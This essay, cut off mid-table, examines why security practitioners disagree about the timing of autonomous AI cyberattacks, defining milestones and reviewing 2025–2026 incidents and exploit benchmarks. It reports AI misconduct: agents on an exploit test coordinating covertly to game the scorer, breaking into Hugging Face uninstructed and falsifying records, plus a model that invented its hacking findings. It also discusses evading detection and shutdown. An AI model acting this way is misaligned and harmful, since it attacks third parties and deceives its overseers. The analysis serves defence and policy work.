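# Why security practitioners disagree about when AI will run cyberattacks on its own

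## What the practitioners disagree about

Security practitioners, who break into networks or defend them for a living, disagree about how soon artificial intelligence (AI) will carry out autonomous operations and how much harm will follow. An autonomous operation is a computer intrusion in which no human makes a decision between the order to start and the result. In August 2026 Kyle Hanslovan, chief executive of the security company Huntress, said autonomous hacking was "very much not theory anymore", as Alspach (2026) reported in *Huntress CEO*. In November Google's analysts described what they believe is the first cyberattack to run from start to finish without human involvement, according to Otto (2026) in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. Other practitioners think the larger warnings go beyond the evidence. In September Dario Amodei,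 chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea "far-fetched", as Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*.

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that AI helps attackers, and Sabin's article ends by saying everyone agrees it is making attacks faster, cheaper and more capable. Some of this has been measured. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), at the research organisation RAND, compared AI agents with humans in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. They concluded that the AI of April 2026 puts offensive capabilities within reach of far more people, including people with no special expertise. In an earlier RAND study, participants had struggled even with AI assistance, and the benefit was not statistically significant.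 Even Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said that attackers mostly still go after known, unfixed flaws, only with more speed and scale, as Matthews (2026) reported in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*. Practitioners disagree about how much of an attack still needs a person, and against which victims.

### An intrusion, stage by stage

Suppose an accounting firm has forty employees who work on Windows laptops, a file server that holds clients' tax records, and a web portal where clients upload documents. An attacker who wants to hold the tax records to ransom has to pass through a series of stages, which practitioners call the kill chain. In reconnaissance, the attacker learns that the portal exists and what software runs it. The attacker then gains first access through a flaw in the portal or with a stolen password. The portal machine holds little worth stealing,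 so the attacker moves to a laptop and from there to the file server. Practitioners call this spread between machines on the same network lateral movement. Along the way, the attacker tries to take over the domain administrator account, which controls every machine and user in a typical corporate Windows network. With that account, the attacker can usually reach the final objective, here the tax records, with little further trouble.

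A vulnerability is a flaw in software or configuration that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using that flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. Suppose the portal's programmers made a mistake in the code that handles uploads. The vulnerability exists from the day the firm installs the portal, but an attacker can't get in through it without an exploit that works on that version with those settings. Many supposed exploits don't work. Hundreds appeared in the days after two vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language common on websites, were patched on October 21, 2026, and according to Otto most of them failed.

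By then the PHP flaws were n-days, which are flaws that the vendor has already disclosed or patched but that remain open on some machines. A zero-day is a flaw the vendor does not yet know about, so no patch exists. If the accounting firm updates its portal once a quarter, an attacker with an n-day may have most of three months to use it and does not need a zero-day. But attackers are also exploiting more zero-days. Otto reported that Google counted 22 exploited in August 2026, up from an average of eight per month in 2025 and 11 per month earlier in 2026.

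A hardened target has current patches and built-in protections against exploitation, and exposes little to the outside. The accounting firm is not hardened, but it may still have endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on each machine that records behaviour, raises alerts and can block a program or isolate the machine. With EDR, an attacker who has a working exploit must also complete the later stages of the attack before an alert leads to a response.

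A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools and a memory, carries out each action the model requests, and returns the result so the model can produce the next request. Any test of an AI attacker therefore measures the model and the harness together. Researchers often run such tests in a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising or measuring attacks. Outside the laboratory, an attacker can rent a commercial model, whose developer may notice the misuse and cut off access, or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. According to Sabin, Anthropic has in a number of cases seen malicious users switch to open models after running into the safeguards on its own model, Claude.

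An operation counts as autonomous here only if no person approves anything after it starts, which is stricter than everyday use of the word. A person may still choose the target and give the start order. According to a summary quoted in *On Anthropic's AI Misuse Report* (Schneier, 2026), AI agents in the misuse cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 increasingly handled reconnaissance, exploitation and data theft, while humans selected targets, set goals and reviewed important outputs. An operation can still be autonomous if humans select the target beforehand, but not if their review decides what happens next, however little of the work they do.

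### Three events under one name

A crux is a question that, once settled, would change a person's view of the timing. "Is AI dangerous?" is not a crux, because two people can both answer yes and still give dates a decade apart. Dates can be compared only if they refer to the same event, and "autonomous attack" can mean at least three different events.

The weak-target milestone is one unattended intrusion into any weak target. The attack is opportunistic, so if the accounting firm has patched its portal, the attacker loses nothing by moving on to another victim. A very low success rate is therefore enough. If an AI agent got into one firm in a hundred, and each attempt were independent, its chance of entering at least one of 300 firms would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

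The chosen-target milestone is reliable intrusion into a chosen, defended target. A targeted attack must succeed against a particular victim, perhaps because this one firm keeps the tax records of a particular politician, and the firm now patches promptly and watches its EDR alerts. Even if its chance stayed at 1 percent, the agent could not count on repetition to rescue it, since the second attempt meets the same patched portal and possibly a defender whom the first attempt has woken up. Errors also compound along the kill chain. An agent that passes each of five stages nine times in ten completes 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of its operations, and to complete 90 percent it would need to pass every stage about 98 percent of the time. (An agent that notices a failed step and recovers does better than this, which is one reason the harness matters.)

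The campaign milestone is an AI system attacking hundreds of victims over weeks or months with nobody tending it. The system then has to stay in operation as well as break in. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) lists evading detection and shutdown, and adapting to evolving defences, among the activities that would keep such an agent running. A single intrusion that is over in an hour may need very little of that.

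These events need not happen in the order above. Long campaigns against poorly secured small firms could well come before reliable entry into a single well-defended target, because a campaign can skip the well-defended ones.

Practitioners can agree on the facts and still disagree about when autonomous attacks will arrive, because they have different milestones in mind. Suppose two incident responders both accept that an AI system has broken into a neglected web server without help and that none can reliably break into a well-run bank, and they expect models to improve at the same rate. One says autonomous attacks have already arrived, meaning attacks on weak targets, while the other says they are years away, meaning attacks on a chosen target such as the bank.

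Something close to this happened in print in March 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had concluded that fully autonomous attacks were not yet possible. Ziegler (2026), in *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong*, replied that his company, XBOW, runs fully autonomous penetration tests against real production systems every day. (A penetration test is a break-in that the system's owner has authorised in order to find flaws.) Ziegler, whose company sells these tests, put the difference down to the report's focus on general-purpose AI. I would expect the word "attack" to explains as much, since

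Practitioners probably disagree partly because they mean different things by "attack". A test can end once the agent has shown that a flaw is real, while the accounting firm's attacker still has a network to cross. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify had a similar complaint about the talk of AI taking over the internet. She told Sabin that the more useful question is what "take over" means operationally.

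### Two outlooks

Google's Heather Adkins, the security entrepreneur Gadi Evron and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier argued in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (October 2025) that change would come fast. They start with the events of that summer. XBOW's system had reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform through which outsiders report flaws to companies, after submitting over 1,000 vulnerabilities in a few months. Seven teams in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, had found 54 new vulnerabilities in four hours of computing. Anthropic had reported that a criminal used Claude to automate a whole attack, including working out how much money to demand.

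They also argue that key later parts of the kill chain are becoming automated, and that attackers could come to search for new vulnerabilities during an operation instead of months ahead. An AI agent doesn't have to beat a human expert to be dangerous, because it only has to excel in one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication. Even a mediocre agent is a threat to an accounting firm if it can try every accounting firm in the country. As the skill, cost and time needed to exploit flaws fall, average criminals gain abilities that only experts used to have. The result could be "a singularity event for cyber attackers", in which attacks accelerate beyond what defenders can handle and nobody can count on having time to patch.

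Two of those three opening cases concern finding vulnerabilities, so the conclusion depends heavily on the premise that skill at running operations will follow skill at finding vulnerabilities. Adkins, Evron and Schneier are also less certain than their phrase about a singularity suggests. They expect the most skilled humans to keep an edge for now and describe a possible future in which networks repair themselves. They give no date and concede that "these are all speculations".

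A year later, Schneier had not softened his view. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, an essay adapted from a talk he gave in August, Schneier (2026) wrote that AIs find and exploit flaws in code "largely autonomously" and are improving "scarily fast". Three other prominent security figures, Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos, had said in March that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them, as Otto (2026) reported in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*.

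Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who heads threat intelligence at the security company SentinelOne, has a different outlook. In September 2026, after AI agents from several laboratories had broken into outside systems, he said the incidents deserved to be taken seriously. But in Johnson (2026), *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, he objects to the conclusions people draw from them. He calls it "magical thinking" to reason that AI will be able to hack everything, therefore can control everything, and therefore will kill everyone. Each step needs its own argument. Entering the accounting firm's file server does not give an attacker lasting control of the firm, let alone of every other firm, and defenders can respond.

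Others quoted in Johnson's article give some practical reasons for that view. Matt Hartman, a former US cybersecurity official, pointed to monitoring agents, restricting their permissions and detecting anomalous behaviour, though he admitted that such controls somewhat reduce capability and speed. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued that Anthropic's most capable models could not copy themselves out and run in the wild, because they need machines that essentially exist only in data centres. That is a good argument against the threat of escaped frontier models, but it applies much less to a criminal who rents computing power to run a smaller open-weight model.

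Guerrero-Saade and the three essayists contradict each other less than their tone suggests. He could accept that AI has passed the weak-target milestone without retracting anything, and they never claim that hacking everything leads to controlling everything. Outlooks also differ within companies. Guerrero-Saade's chief executive, Tomer Weingarten, told a conference in October that every assumption behind security had been "totally shattered into pieces" within a year (Alspach, *SentinelOne CEO's 5 Boldest AI Statements At OneCon 2026*, 2026). In *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior* (2026), Schneier says he dislikes the phrase "going rogue" and complains that people now call almost anything off-script "hacking".

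Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender wrote in The Hacker News in April 2026 that optimists and sceptics "can be right at the same time". Every AI attack his team had analysed was technically worse than the work of an average human attacker, but mediocre attacks can still be profitable if they are cheap and the victims all run the same standard software. Zugec also argues that a clumsy agent sets off alarms, but that this only hurts the attacker if somebody is watching, and that investigators often find a victim's systems had recorded clear signs of intrusion which nobody acted on.

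One of Zugec's sceptical premises has held up badly. He argued that language models favour the most probable answer, whereas hacking means finding the improbable flaw, although he allowed that newer models were starting to find complex vulnerabilities. That same month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes that result but still calls autonomous attacks "largely aspirational", because attackers had not deployed what the laboratory had achieved. That view was reasonable in the spring, before the incidents of the summer and autumn, and it is another example of how people can accept a striking capability and still expect its use to come late.

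Once two practitioners have agreed on a milestone, five cruxes account for much of the distance that remains between their dates:

- Exploit reliability: do AI-written exploits work dependably on hardened targets, or mainly on machines that their owners have neglected?
- Detection: can an AI operator stay unnoticed by EDR and the people who watch it, or finish before they respond?
- Knowledge of the target: can an AI learn enough about one particular network, including the oddities that no manual describes, to reach a chosen objective inside it?
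- The link between finding bugs and running operations: does progress at discovering vulnerabilities bring progress at the rest of the kill chain, or can one race ahead while the other lags?
- Attacker economics: do AI agents make unattended attacks pay, as *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues, once the attacker has covered the cost of computing and of all the attempts that fail?

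## Whether an unattended intrusion has already happened

Practitioners also disagree about whether an AI system has already broken into a weak target without a person making decisions during the attack. If one has, the weak-target milestone has already been reached and does not have to be forecast. Incident reports up to December 2026 describe several possible cases.

The definition needs refining because it also covers worms, which have broken into computers unattended since at least 1988, when the Morris worm spread across the early internet. Nobody approves a worm's actions once it is released, but its author has decided in advance which flaws it will use and what it will do on each machine. Practitioners who argue about AI want to know whether a system can make those choices itself after the start order, on machines its operator has never seen.

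### The espionage campaign of November 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, records that the attackers had Claude Code exploit a flaw in an internet-facing system to gain initial access.

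People chose the targets and, according to Anthropic, stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion, for example to approve the move from reconnaissance to exploitation and to decide which data to take. The campaign was therefore not autonomous, however much of the work the AI did.

The attacks would have gone much worse without those people if they were catching the agent's mistakes, rather than approving whatever it proposed. There is some evidence that they were catching mistakes. Anthropic said that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting that it had obtained passwords that turned out not to work, so somebody had to check its claims. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

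Several practitioners doubted the report when it came out, mainly because Anthropic had published no technical indicators, the traces that let other defenders search their own records for the same attacker. Without them, nobody outside the company could confirm the account. Some also pointed out that the attackers had mostly used ordinary open-source tools. These doubts concern how new and effective the campaign was. They matter less for the milestones, because the campaign passes none of them even if Anthropic's account is entirely accurate.

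### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a known vulnerability in a program and submit a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices analysing about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

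An estimated 30 to 40 percent of ExploitGym's target programs cannot be exploited through the vulnerability the task specifies. Agents stuck on these impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They were supposed to run in isolation, but some found they could leave one another notes on an internal server that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between July 8 and July 13.

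Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without exploiting anything. Their reasoning shows that they kept going because they expected the scoring program to check how each agent had obtained its flag and fail any that had taken a shortcut. OpenAI had apparently never implemented such a check. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

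On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the afternoon of July 11 agents were running their own commands on the company's servers, and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They also copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut them off on July 13.

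Agents chose the target and made the decisions during the attack. One of them sent out hundreds of assignments, which other agents split up and passed on. People at OpenAI had earlier turned off the classifiers that block hacking requests, to measure the models' full ability. In late June, an alert led responders to agents using a similar message board in an earlier run, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Neither decision steered the attack on Hugging Face, so the break-in clearly meets the definition of an autonomous operation.

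Some analysts dispute this conclusion. In ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026), Arun Sundararajan of New York University attributed that summer's incidents to people who set an objective and failed to build a secure enough test environment. That is a fair account of who was to blame, but it doesn't mean a person took part in the agents' decisions, and the instruction that started the agents didn't mention the victim.

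The missing safeguards matter more to whether an outsider could get the same result from a commercial product. METR thought the classifiers would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI never intended to release that model, so a criminal could not have rented it in July 2026.

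It is harder to say how well Hugging Face had defended itself. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called it well secured in the ABC News article and asked what chance a rural hospital would have. According to SecurityBrief UK, the company's own AI-assisted monitoring flagged the compromise, and its investigators reconstructed events from a log of more than 17,000 entries. But Hugging Face's business is to accept and process files from strangers, so it can hardly limit its exposure to outsiders as a hardened target does. The agents were also helped by credentials that other people had left exposed. Hugging Face was clearly a harder target than a neglected web server and probably an easier one than a well-run bank.

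The break-in does not establish that AI has passed the chosen-target milestone. The agents targeted this particular company and got deep into it, but the milestone requires reliability, and one success is little evidence of that. A method that works only 5 percent of the time can still succeed on its first try. The agents also failed to achieve their goal, because they had not found a general way to fool the scorer by the time Hugging Face cut them off.

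The incident does weaken one argument for putting the chosen-target milestone far off, which is that an unreliable agent can't succeed through repetition when every attempt meets the same defences. Hundreds of agents worked in parallel against Hugging Face. When one found a way to make the company's servers disclose data, another reproduced it and posted the result, and hundreds more switched to building on it. A method that perhaps one agent in several hundred would have found was soon available to all of them. This kind of repetition works as long as the defender is slow to shut the attackers out, and Hugging Face took about two days to do so after the first disclosure of data.

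Few intrusions are this well documented. On July 16, five days before OpenAI's first public statement, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion into the company's systems "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in.

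METR's investigators acknowledge several limits to their account. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information. There was so much text that they had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Roughly 7 percent of the transcripts contained records that the attacking agents had falsified, though METR found only small tests of falsification. These problems could well have distorted details, but it is hard to see how they could have hidden a human operator.

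There were other victims that summer besides Hugging Face. According to ABC News, Anthropic disclosed three attacks that its models had carried out during tests, and Meta disclosed one. In those cases the model already had internet access, whether by design or by mistake, so it did not need to escape first. Someone who thinks the Hugging Face attack was a freak event would still have to explain these.

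### Criminals who hand over part of the work

All of those intrusions began in a laboratory. Criminals have different models and aims, and what they have handed over to AI varies a good deal. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google's John Hultquist assumed that every attacker now uses AI in some part of their work. That makes it more useful to ask which decisions attackers still make themselves than whether they use AI.

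In September 2026 Google described an attack that took less than six hours to build and launch and stole thousands of login credentials. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, a suspected criminal first broke into an organisation's cloud. The attacker then built a framework from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt, agent instructions and prepared playbooks, and used it to scan for and harvest credentials from inside the victim's cloud. The framework fixed its own errors and changed its network addresses without an operator.

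The facts come partly from Mandiant, Google's incident response unit, which traced the campaign, so they probably rest on more than the attacker's own files. ITPro says the AI agents also carried out the original cloud break-in, whereas CyberInsider and SiliconANGLE say the attacker broke in first and assembled the agents afterwards. If those two are right, a person took the first step and the AI automated what followed. Google did not treat the case as fully autonomous. It said in the same September report that it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets, as Riley (2026) recalled two months later in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*.

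Other criminals can use ready-made tools. Security testers have built agentic penetration-testing frameworks, which let a language model plan and carry out a break-in with standard tools, and several are free to download. On October 30, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) warned that attackers were using one called ARTEX, and others like it, in "highly-automated intrusions". "Highly automated" is a weaker claim than "autonomous", and it mostly fits the known cases. Riley reports that attackers used such frameworks to automate individual steps of live intrusions. One attacker used a framework called CAIRN during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector, and another used a customised version of PentAGI from late August to early October to scan organisations in Asia for vulnerabilities.

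Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives the clearest view of how work is divided between an attacker and an AI agent. It followed a Chinese-speaking attacker who used the messaging app Telegram to direct an agent running on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. Without human intervention, the agent listed potential targets and their flaws, obtained exploit tools and started attacks. The attacker also exploited targets by hand, and the confirmed damage came from that manual work. Someone counting attacks launched would therefore record an autonomous campaign, even though the agent may not have achieved any successful intrusions.

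Attackers have also let agents work unattended inside deliberately chosen targets, at least for one stage. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026), from the security company Hunt.io, describes an agent that was mapping the ministry's network by itself when researchers found the operation in July. The attackers' server held stolen credentials and scripts written for this target, which suggests that a good deal of preparation preceded the unattended stage.

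In scale, the closest attack to the campaign milestone was on users of PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. Four days after two flaws in PaperCut were disclosed, an attacker who had probably used language models to write the exploits hit hundreds of organisations. Riley reports that, according to the security company GreyNoise, the attacker gained domain administrator rights at one of them within minutes. *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (Information Age, 2026) reports that AI also helped test vulnerabilities and compile the list of targets. Hundreds of victims is the right order of magnitude for the milestone, but a burst of attacks soon after a disclosure does not show that the system could run unattended for weeks.

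### exploit_agent

Google's November 2026 report goes further than any of these. Its investigators found a system they named exploit_agent on a staging server (a machine where attackers keep tools and stolen data) that someone had left exposed to the internet. The system connects several language models, some run by outside providers and some on the attacker's own machines. It continually compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, infers the flaw from the changes, drafts an exploit, and launches it without anyone's approval.

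The server also held victims' data, which pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. It had scripts for guessing passwords, exploring a network from the inside and installing webshells, which are small hidden programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely. The comments in the code were in Russian. One was an instruction in a configuration file to enter access keys there and "not in the chat", which reads like a chatbot's advice to someone it had just written the file for.

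Google says in the subtitle of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that agentic activity "Crosses a Significant Threshold". Kelli Vanderlee, a co-author, told Information Age that this was the first attacker her team had identified who used language models to find the vulnerability, write the exploit and use it to gain unauthorised access. A comparison with worms supports her, because a worm's author had to choose in advance which flaws it would use, whereas exploit_agent makes that choice itself. Whoever started it did not need to know which flaws it would use, since many of the relevant patches might not exist yet.

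The sceptical reading is that exploit_agent automates what criminals have done for decades: firing exploits for recently patched flaws at every website that hasn't installed the patch. The evidence fits this reading too. The flaws were n-days, and the apparent victims were in sectors not known for strong security. Otto notes that the tools included a script that deleted rival attackers' webshells, which suggests the attackers expected targets weak enough that others had already broken in. In Information Age, Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, described only an "attempted break-in" by a system that needs nobody to direct its individual moves. He added that government-backed attackers keep an edge in long, targeted operations.

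These two readings are compatible because Google is describing who makes the decisions, while the sceptics are describing how hard the victims were to breach. Someone who accepts both can conclude that attackers have passed the weak-target milestone but not the chosen-target one.

A stronger objection is that finding a tool and stolen data on the same server does not prove that the tool stole the data. The password-guessing scripts could have done it, or a person could have, as in the case that Unit 42 followed. Vanderlee goes beyond this circumstantial evidence by saying that the attacker used the models to get into organisations. But press accounts differ on how much people were involved. Otto reports an attack with no human in the loop at any stage, while Lazzaroni (2026), in *Google découvre une véritable usine à pirater pilotée par l'IA*, writes of "limited" human intervention. Google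 also has a commercial interest in the finding, since *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) uses it to promote the company's AI-based defence product.

The exploit_agent system has probably broken into at least one weak website unattended. It tries every new patch against many sites, so even a tiny success rate would be enough, and its operator evidently thought it worth running. But the case for the weak-target milestone doesn't depend on it, because the Hugging Face intrusion was against a harder target and is far better documented. The exploit_agent case adds an example of a criminal doing this on purpose.

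### The cases against the milestones

| Case | Human decisions after the start | Weak target | Chosen target | Campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, reported November 2025 | About four to six per intrusion | No | No | No |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | None | Yes | One success, reliability unknown | No, it lasted days |
| Six-hour credential theft, reported September 2026 | A person probably made the first break-in | Later steps only | No | No |
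| ARTEX, CAIRN and PentAGI in criminal hands, autumn 2026 | People still ran parts of the known intrusions | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Attacker followed by Unit 42 | Manual work achieved the confirmed damage | Attempts only | No | No |
| Thai finance ministry, July 2026 | None while the agent mapped the network | Not applicable | One stage only | No |
| PaperCut users, August and September 2026 | Unknown | Possible | No | Hundreds of victims, but no long unattended run shown |
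| exploit_agent, reported November 2026 | None, according to Google | Probably | No | Designed for it, not demonstrated |

One case firmly shows an unattended intrusion against a weak target, and another probably does. No case shows that such intrusions work reliably against a chosen target, and there is even less evidence of an unattended campaign. However, exploit_agent's design suits a long campaign because it keeps working as long as vendors publish patches.

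### What incident records leave out

A blank in the table is weak evidence that something hasn't happened. Researchers learned of exploit_agent and the operation against the Thai ministry because someone had left a server open. They learned the same way of a group that used AI tools against web servers around the world, which Cisco Talos, the research arm of the network company Cisco, calls UAT-10147. The known criminal cases are therefore skewed towards careless attackers. A competent group with a well-run agent would appear in the table only if a victim noticed the intrusion and worked out that an AI was behind it.

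Victims often don't notice intrusions. ABC News reported that no victim detected any of the three attacks by Anthropic's models. The public knows about them because Anthropic disclosed them, which a criminal would not do. Three attacks are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show that autonomous intrusions can go undetected. The true number is higher than the number on record by an unknown amount.

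Failed attempts are missing as well, which skews the record in the opposite direction. UAT-10147's server held a target list of roughly 170,000 web addresses, according to CyberInsider. The list's length shows the group's ambition but not how many of the sites it entered. If it entered 170, its success rate was 0.1 percent, and if it entered 17,000, the rate was 10 percent. Either result would pass the weak-target milestone, but the two would lead to very different expectations about chosen targets. Incident reports start from a success and work backwards, so they seldom give the number of attempts. Controlled tests do, so they are better evidence of reliability than incidents are.

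The hardest thing to establish is how many people were involved. Someone who reads an agent's output and types "go on" leaves no trace on the victim's machines, and an attacker who directs an agent over Telegram looks much the same from outside as one who has left it unattended. Speed is a clue, since no one can approve thousands of actions an hour one at a time, but a person can still approve the few most important ones. Hugging Face correctly inferred from its own logs that an autonomous system was behind the attack. Proof that nobody was directing it came later, from the attacker's side, when OpenAI gave METR the agents' transcripts. No outsider has published a comparable record for exploit_agent or the other criminal cases.

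## Whether AI-written exploits work reliably on hardened targets

Controlled tests can show how often an AI-written exploit works, but the rate depends on what counts as working. Practitioners who cite impressive results and those who cite dismal ones for the same models are often using different definitions.

### From a crash to a dependable exploit

Take the flaw in the code that handles uploads to the accounting firm's portal. An attacker who works on it can reach five points, each harder than the one before:

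1. **Crash.** A malformed document makes the portal stop. The attacker knows that something is wrong in the code, but perhaps not what, or whether it is any use.
2. **Proof of concept.** The attacker can trigger the flaw at will and show that this flaw is responsible, for example because the same document crashes the vulnerable version and does nothing to the patched one.
3. **Lab exploit.** The attacker takes control of a copy of the portal, on a machine whose version and settings the attacker knows and can restart after each failure.
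4. **Portable exploit.** The attacker takes control of portals that belong to strangers, whose versions and settings the attacker does not know in advance.
5. **Dependable exploit.** The attacker does this without crashing the portal, and nearly always on the first attempt.

Journalists and companies often call a lab exploit a "proof of concept", which makes it sound weaker than it is. But the difference between a lab exploit and one that works across different systems is easy to underestimate. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published two Linux exploits that the model had written, and noted in a footnote that rebuilding the system with different settings would probably break them.

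### What hardening adds

Many of the worst flaws are memory errors, which let an attacker make a program write data outside the space set aside for it. To guard against this, modern systems place code and data at random positions in memory, so an attacker doesn't know what they are overwriting. They also block anything stored as data from running. Some keep a check value beside sensitive data and stop the program if the value changes.

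A sandbox limits the damage once those protections have failed. It confines one component, so an attacker who controls that component still doesn't control the machine. Chrome has two sandboxes, one inside the other. The inner one surrounds the memory that a web page's programs use, and the outer one separates the page from the rest of the computer.

An attacker usually needs a chain of flaws to exploit a hardened target: one to learn where things are in memory, another to overwrite something useful, and perhaps two more to escape sandboxes. The chance of failure grows with each flaw the exploit depends on, as it does with each stage of the kill chain.

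Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic distinguish protections that are hard barriers, such as randomizing memory addresses, from those that mainly make an attacker's work tedious. They expect the second kind to lose much of its value because a model can get through tedious steps quickly.

### The sceptical argument

The case against AI-written exploits working reliably on hardened targets has three premises. The first is that language models do best on shallow flaws, and the second is that hardened targets can be breached only by chaining deep ones. The third is that an attacker can't make up for a low success rate by trying again, because a failed attempt may alert the defender and reveal the flaw to the vendor, who will fix it. If all three hold, AI-written exploits will mostly threaten neglected machines, and the chosen-target milestone is a long way off.

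Ari Herbert-Voss, chief executive of the security company RunSybil, made a similar argument at the Black Hat Asia conference, according to a daily.dev summary of a Dark Reading article. He compared language models to fuzzing, a bug-hunting method that took off in the 2000s. A fuzzer feeds a program enormous numbers of random inputs and records which ones crash it. Experts still had to work out which crashes mattered, and Herbert-Voss expects the same to hold for language models. He accepted that they speed up bug hunting dramatically and can now chain exploits by themselves, but he argued that people remain essential for validating the findings and judging their real-world effect.

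Carlini and colleagues also cite the history of fuzzing, and draw a more worrying lesson for the short term. Fuzzers helped attackers find flaws faster, as people had feared, and only later became a standard defensive tool.

I don't think the comparison with fuzzers works well for attackers. A fuzzer only produces crashes, and human experts had to turn them into dependable exploits. Language models now do part of that work. Attackers can also largely validate an exploit themselves by checking whether it gives them control of a test machine. Herbert-Voss's point about validation therefore applies better to a software vendor sorting a thousand AI-written bug reports than to a criminal who needs one working exploit. But judging the effect on a real organisation requires knowledge of the target.

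One of his own figures also supports the other side. He said the time from a bug to a working exploit fell from five months in 2023 to ten hours in 2026. At that speed, an organisation that installs patches monthly is no longer fairly safe.

### How shallow the flaws are

Herbert-Voss said that Mythos showed major gains only on shallow, low-severity bugs. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's April report, in which Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview, the version announced that month, had found thousands of flaws of high or critical severity. The model assigned those ratings, but outside experts checked 198 of its reports and agreed with the exact rating in 89 percent of them.

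Later figures for the whole industry are similar. According to Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, about half of the flaws that AI discovers allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on the machine from elsewhere and is usually what an attacker wants. Microsoft's David Weston said at the Black Hat conference in August that AI was ending the scarcity of critical flaws, as IANS's *MSFT Agentic Security Lead Says AI Is Making Critical Vulnerabilities Less Rare* (2026) reports. But these claims are about what a flaw would allow if somebody wrote a good exploit for it, and they don't show that anyone has.

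Part of the trouble is that "shallow" can mean easy to find, easy to exploit or minor in effect, and a flaw can be one of these without being the others. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw was subtle enough that reviewers had missed it for decades, but an attacker can only use it to crash the machine. The model also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related system, and wrote an exploit that gives anyone on the internet full control of certain file servers, with no human help after the first request. That flaw was about as severe as flaws get, but it was fairly simple to exploit because none of the protections that would normally have stood in the way applied to that code. The FreeBSD exploit is therefore only weak evidence that models can beat hardening, though it is good evidence that they can work unaided.

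### Chains against protected software

Two benchmarks published in May 2026 measure exploit writing more systematically. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' programs. ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face, covers 898 known flaws in a wider range of software. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on both. Mythos Preview's results varied greatly with which protections the testers left on.

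| What Mythos Preview attacked | Protections | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine | Browser's sandbox and other outer layers missing | 181 working exploits; the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 managed 2 |
| Known Linux flaws, starting from an ordinary user's account | On | More than half of 40 attempts gave full control |
| New Linux flaws, starting from the network | On | No working exploit after several thousand scans |
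| ExploitBench, 41 flaws | On | Control of V8 for 18 flaws, or 21 counting a variant with extra reminders |
| ExploitGym, 898 flaws | Off | 157 successes, with two hours for each task |

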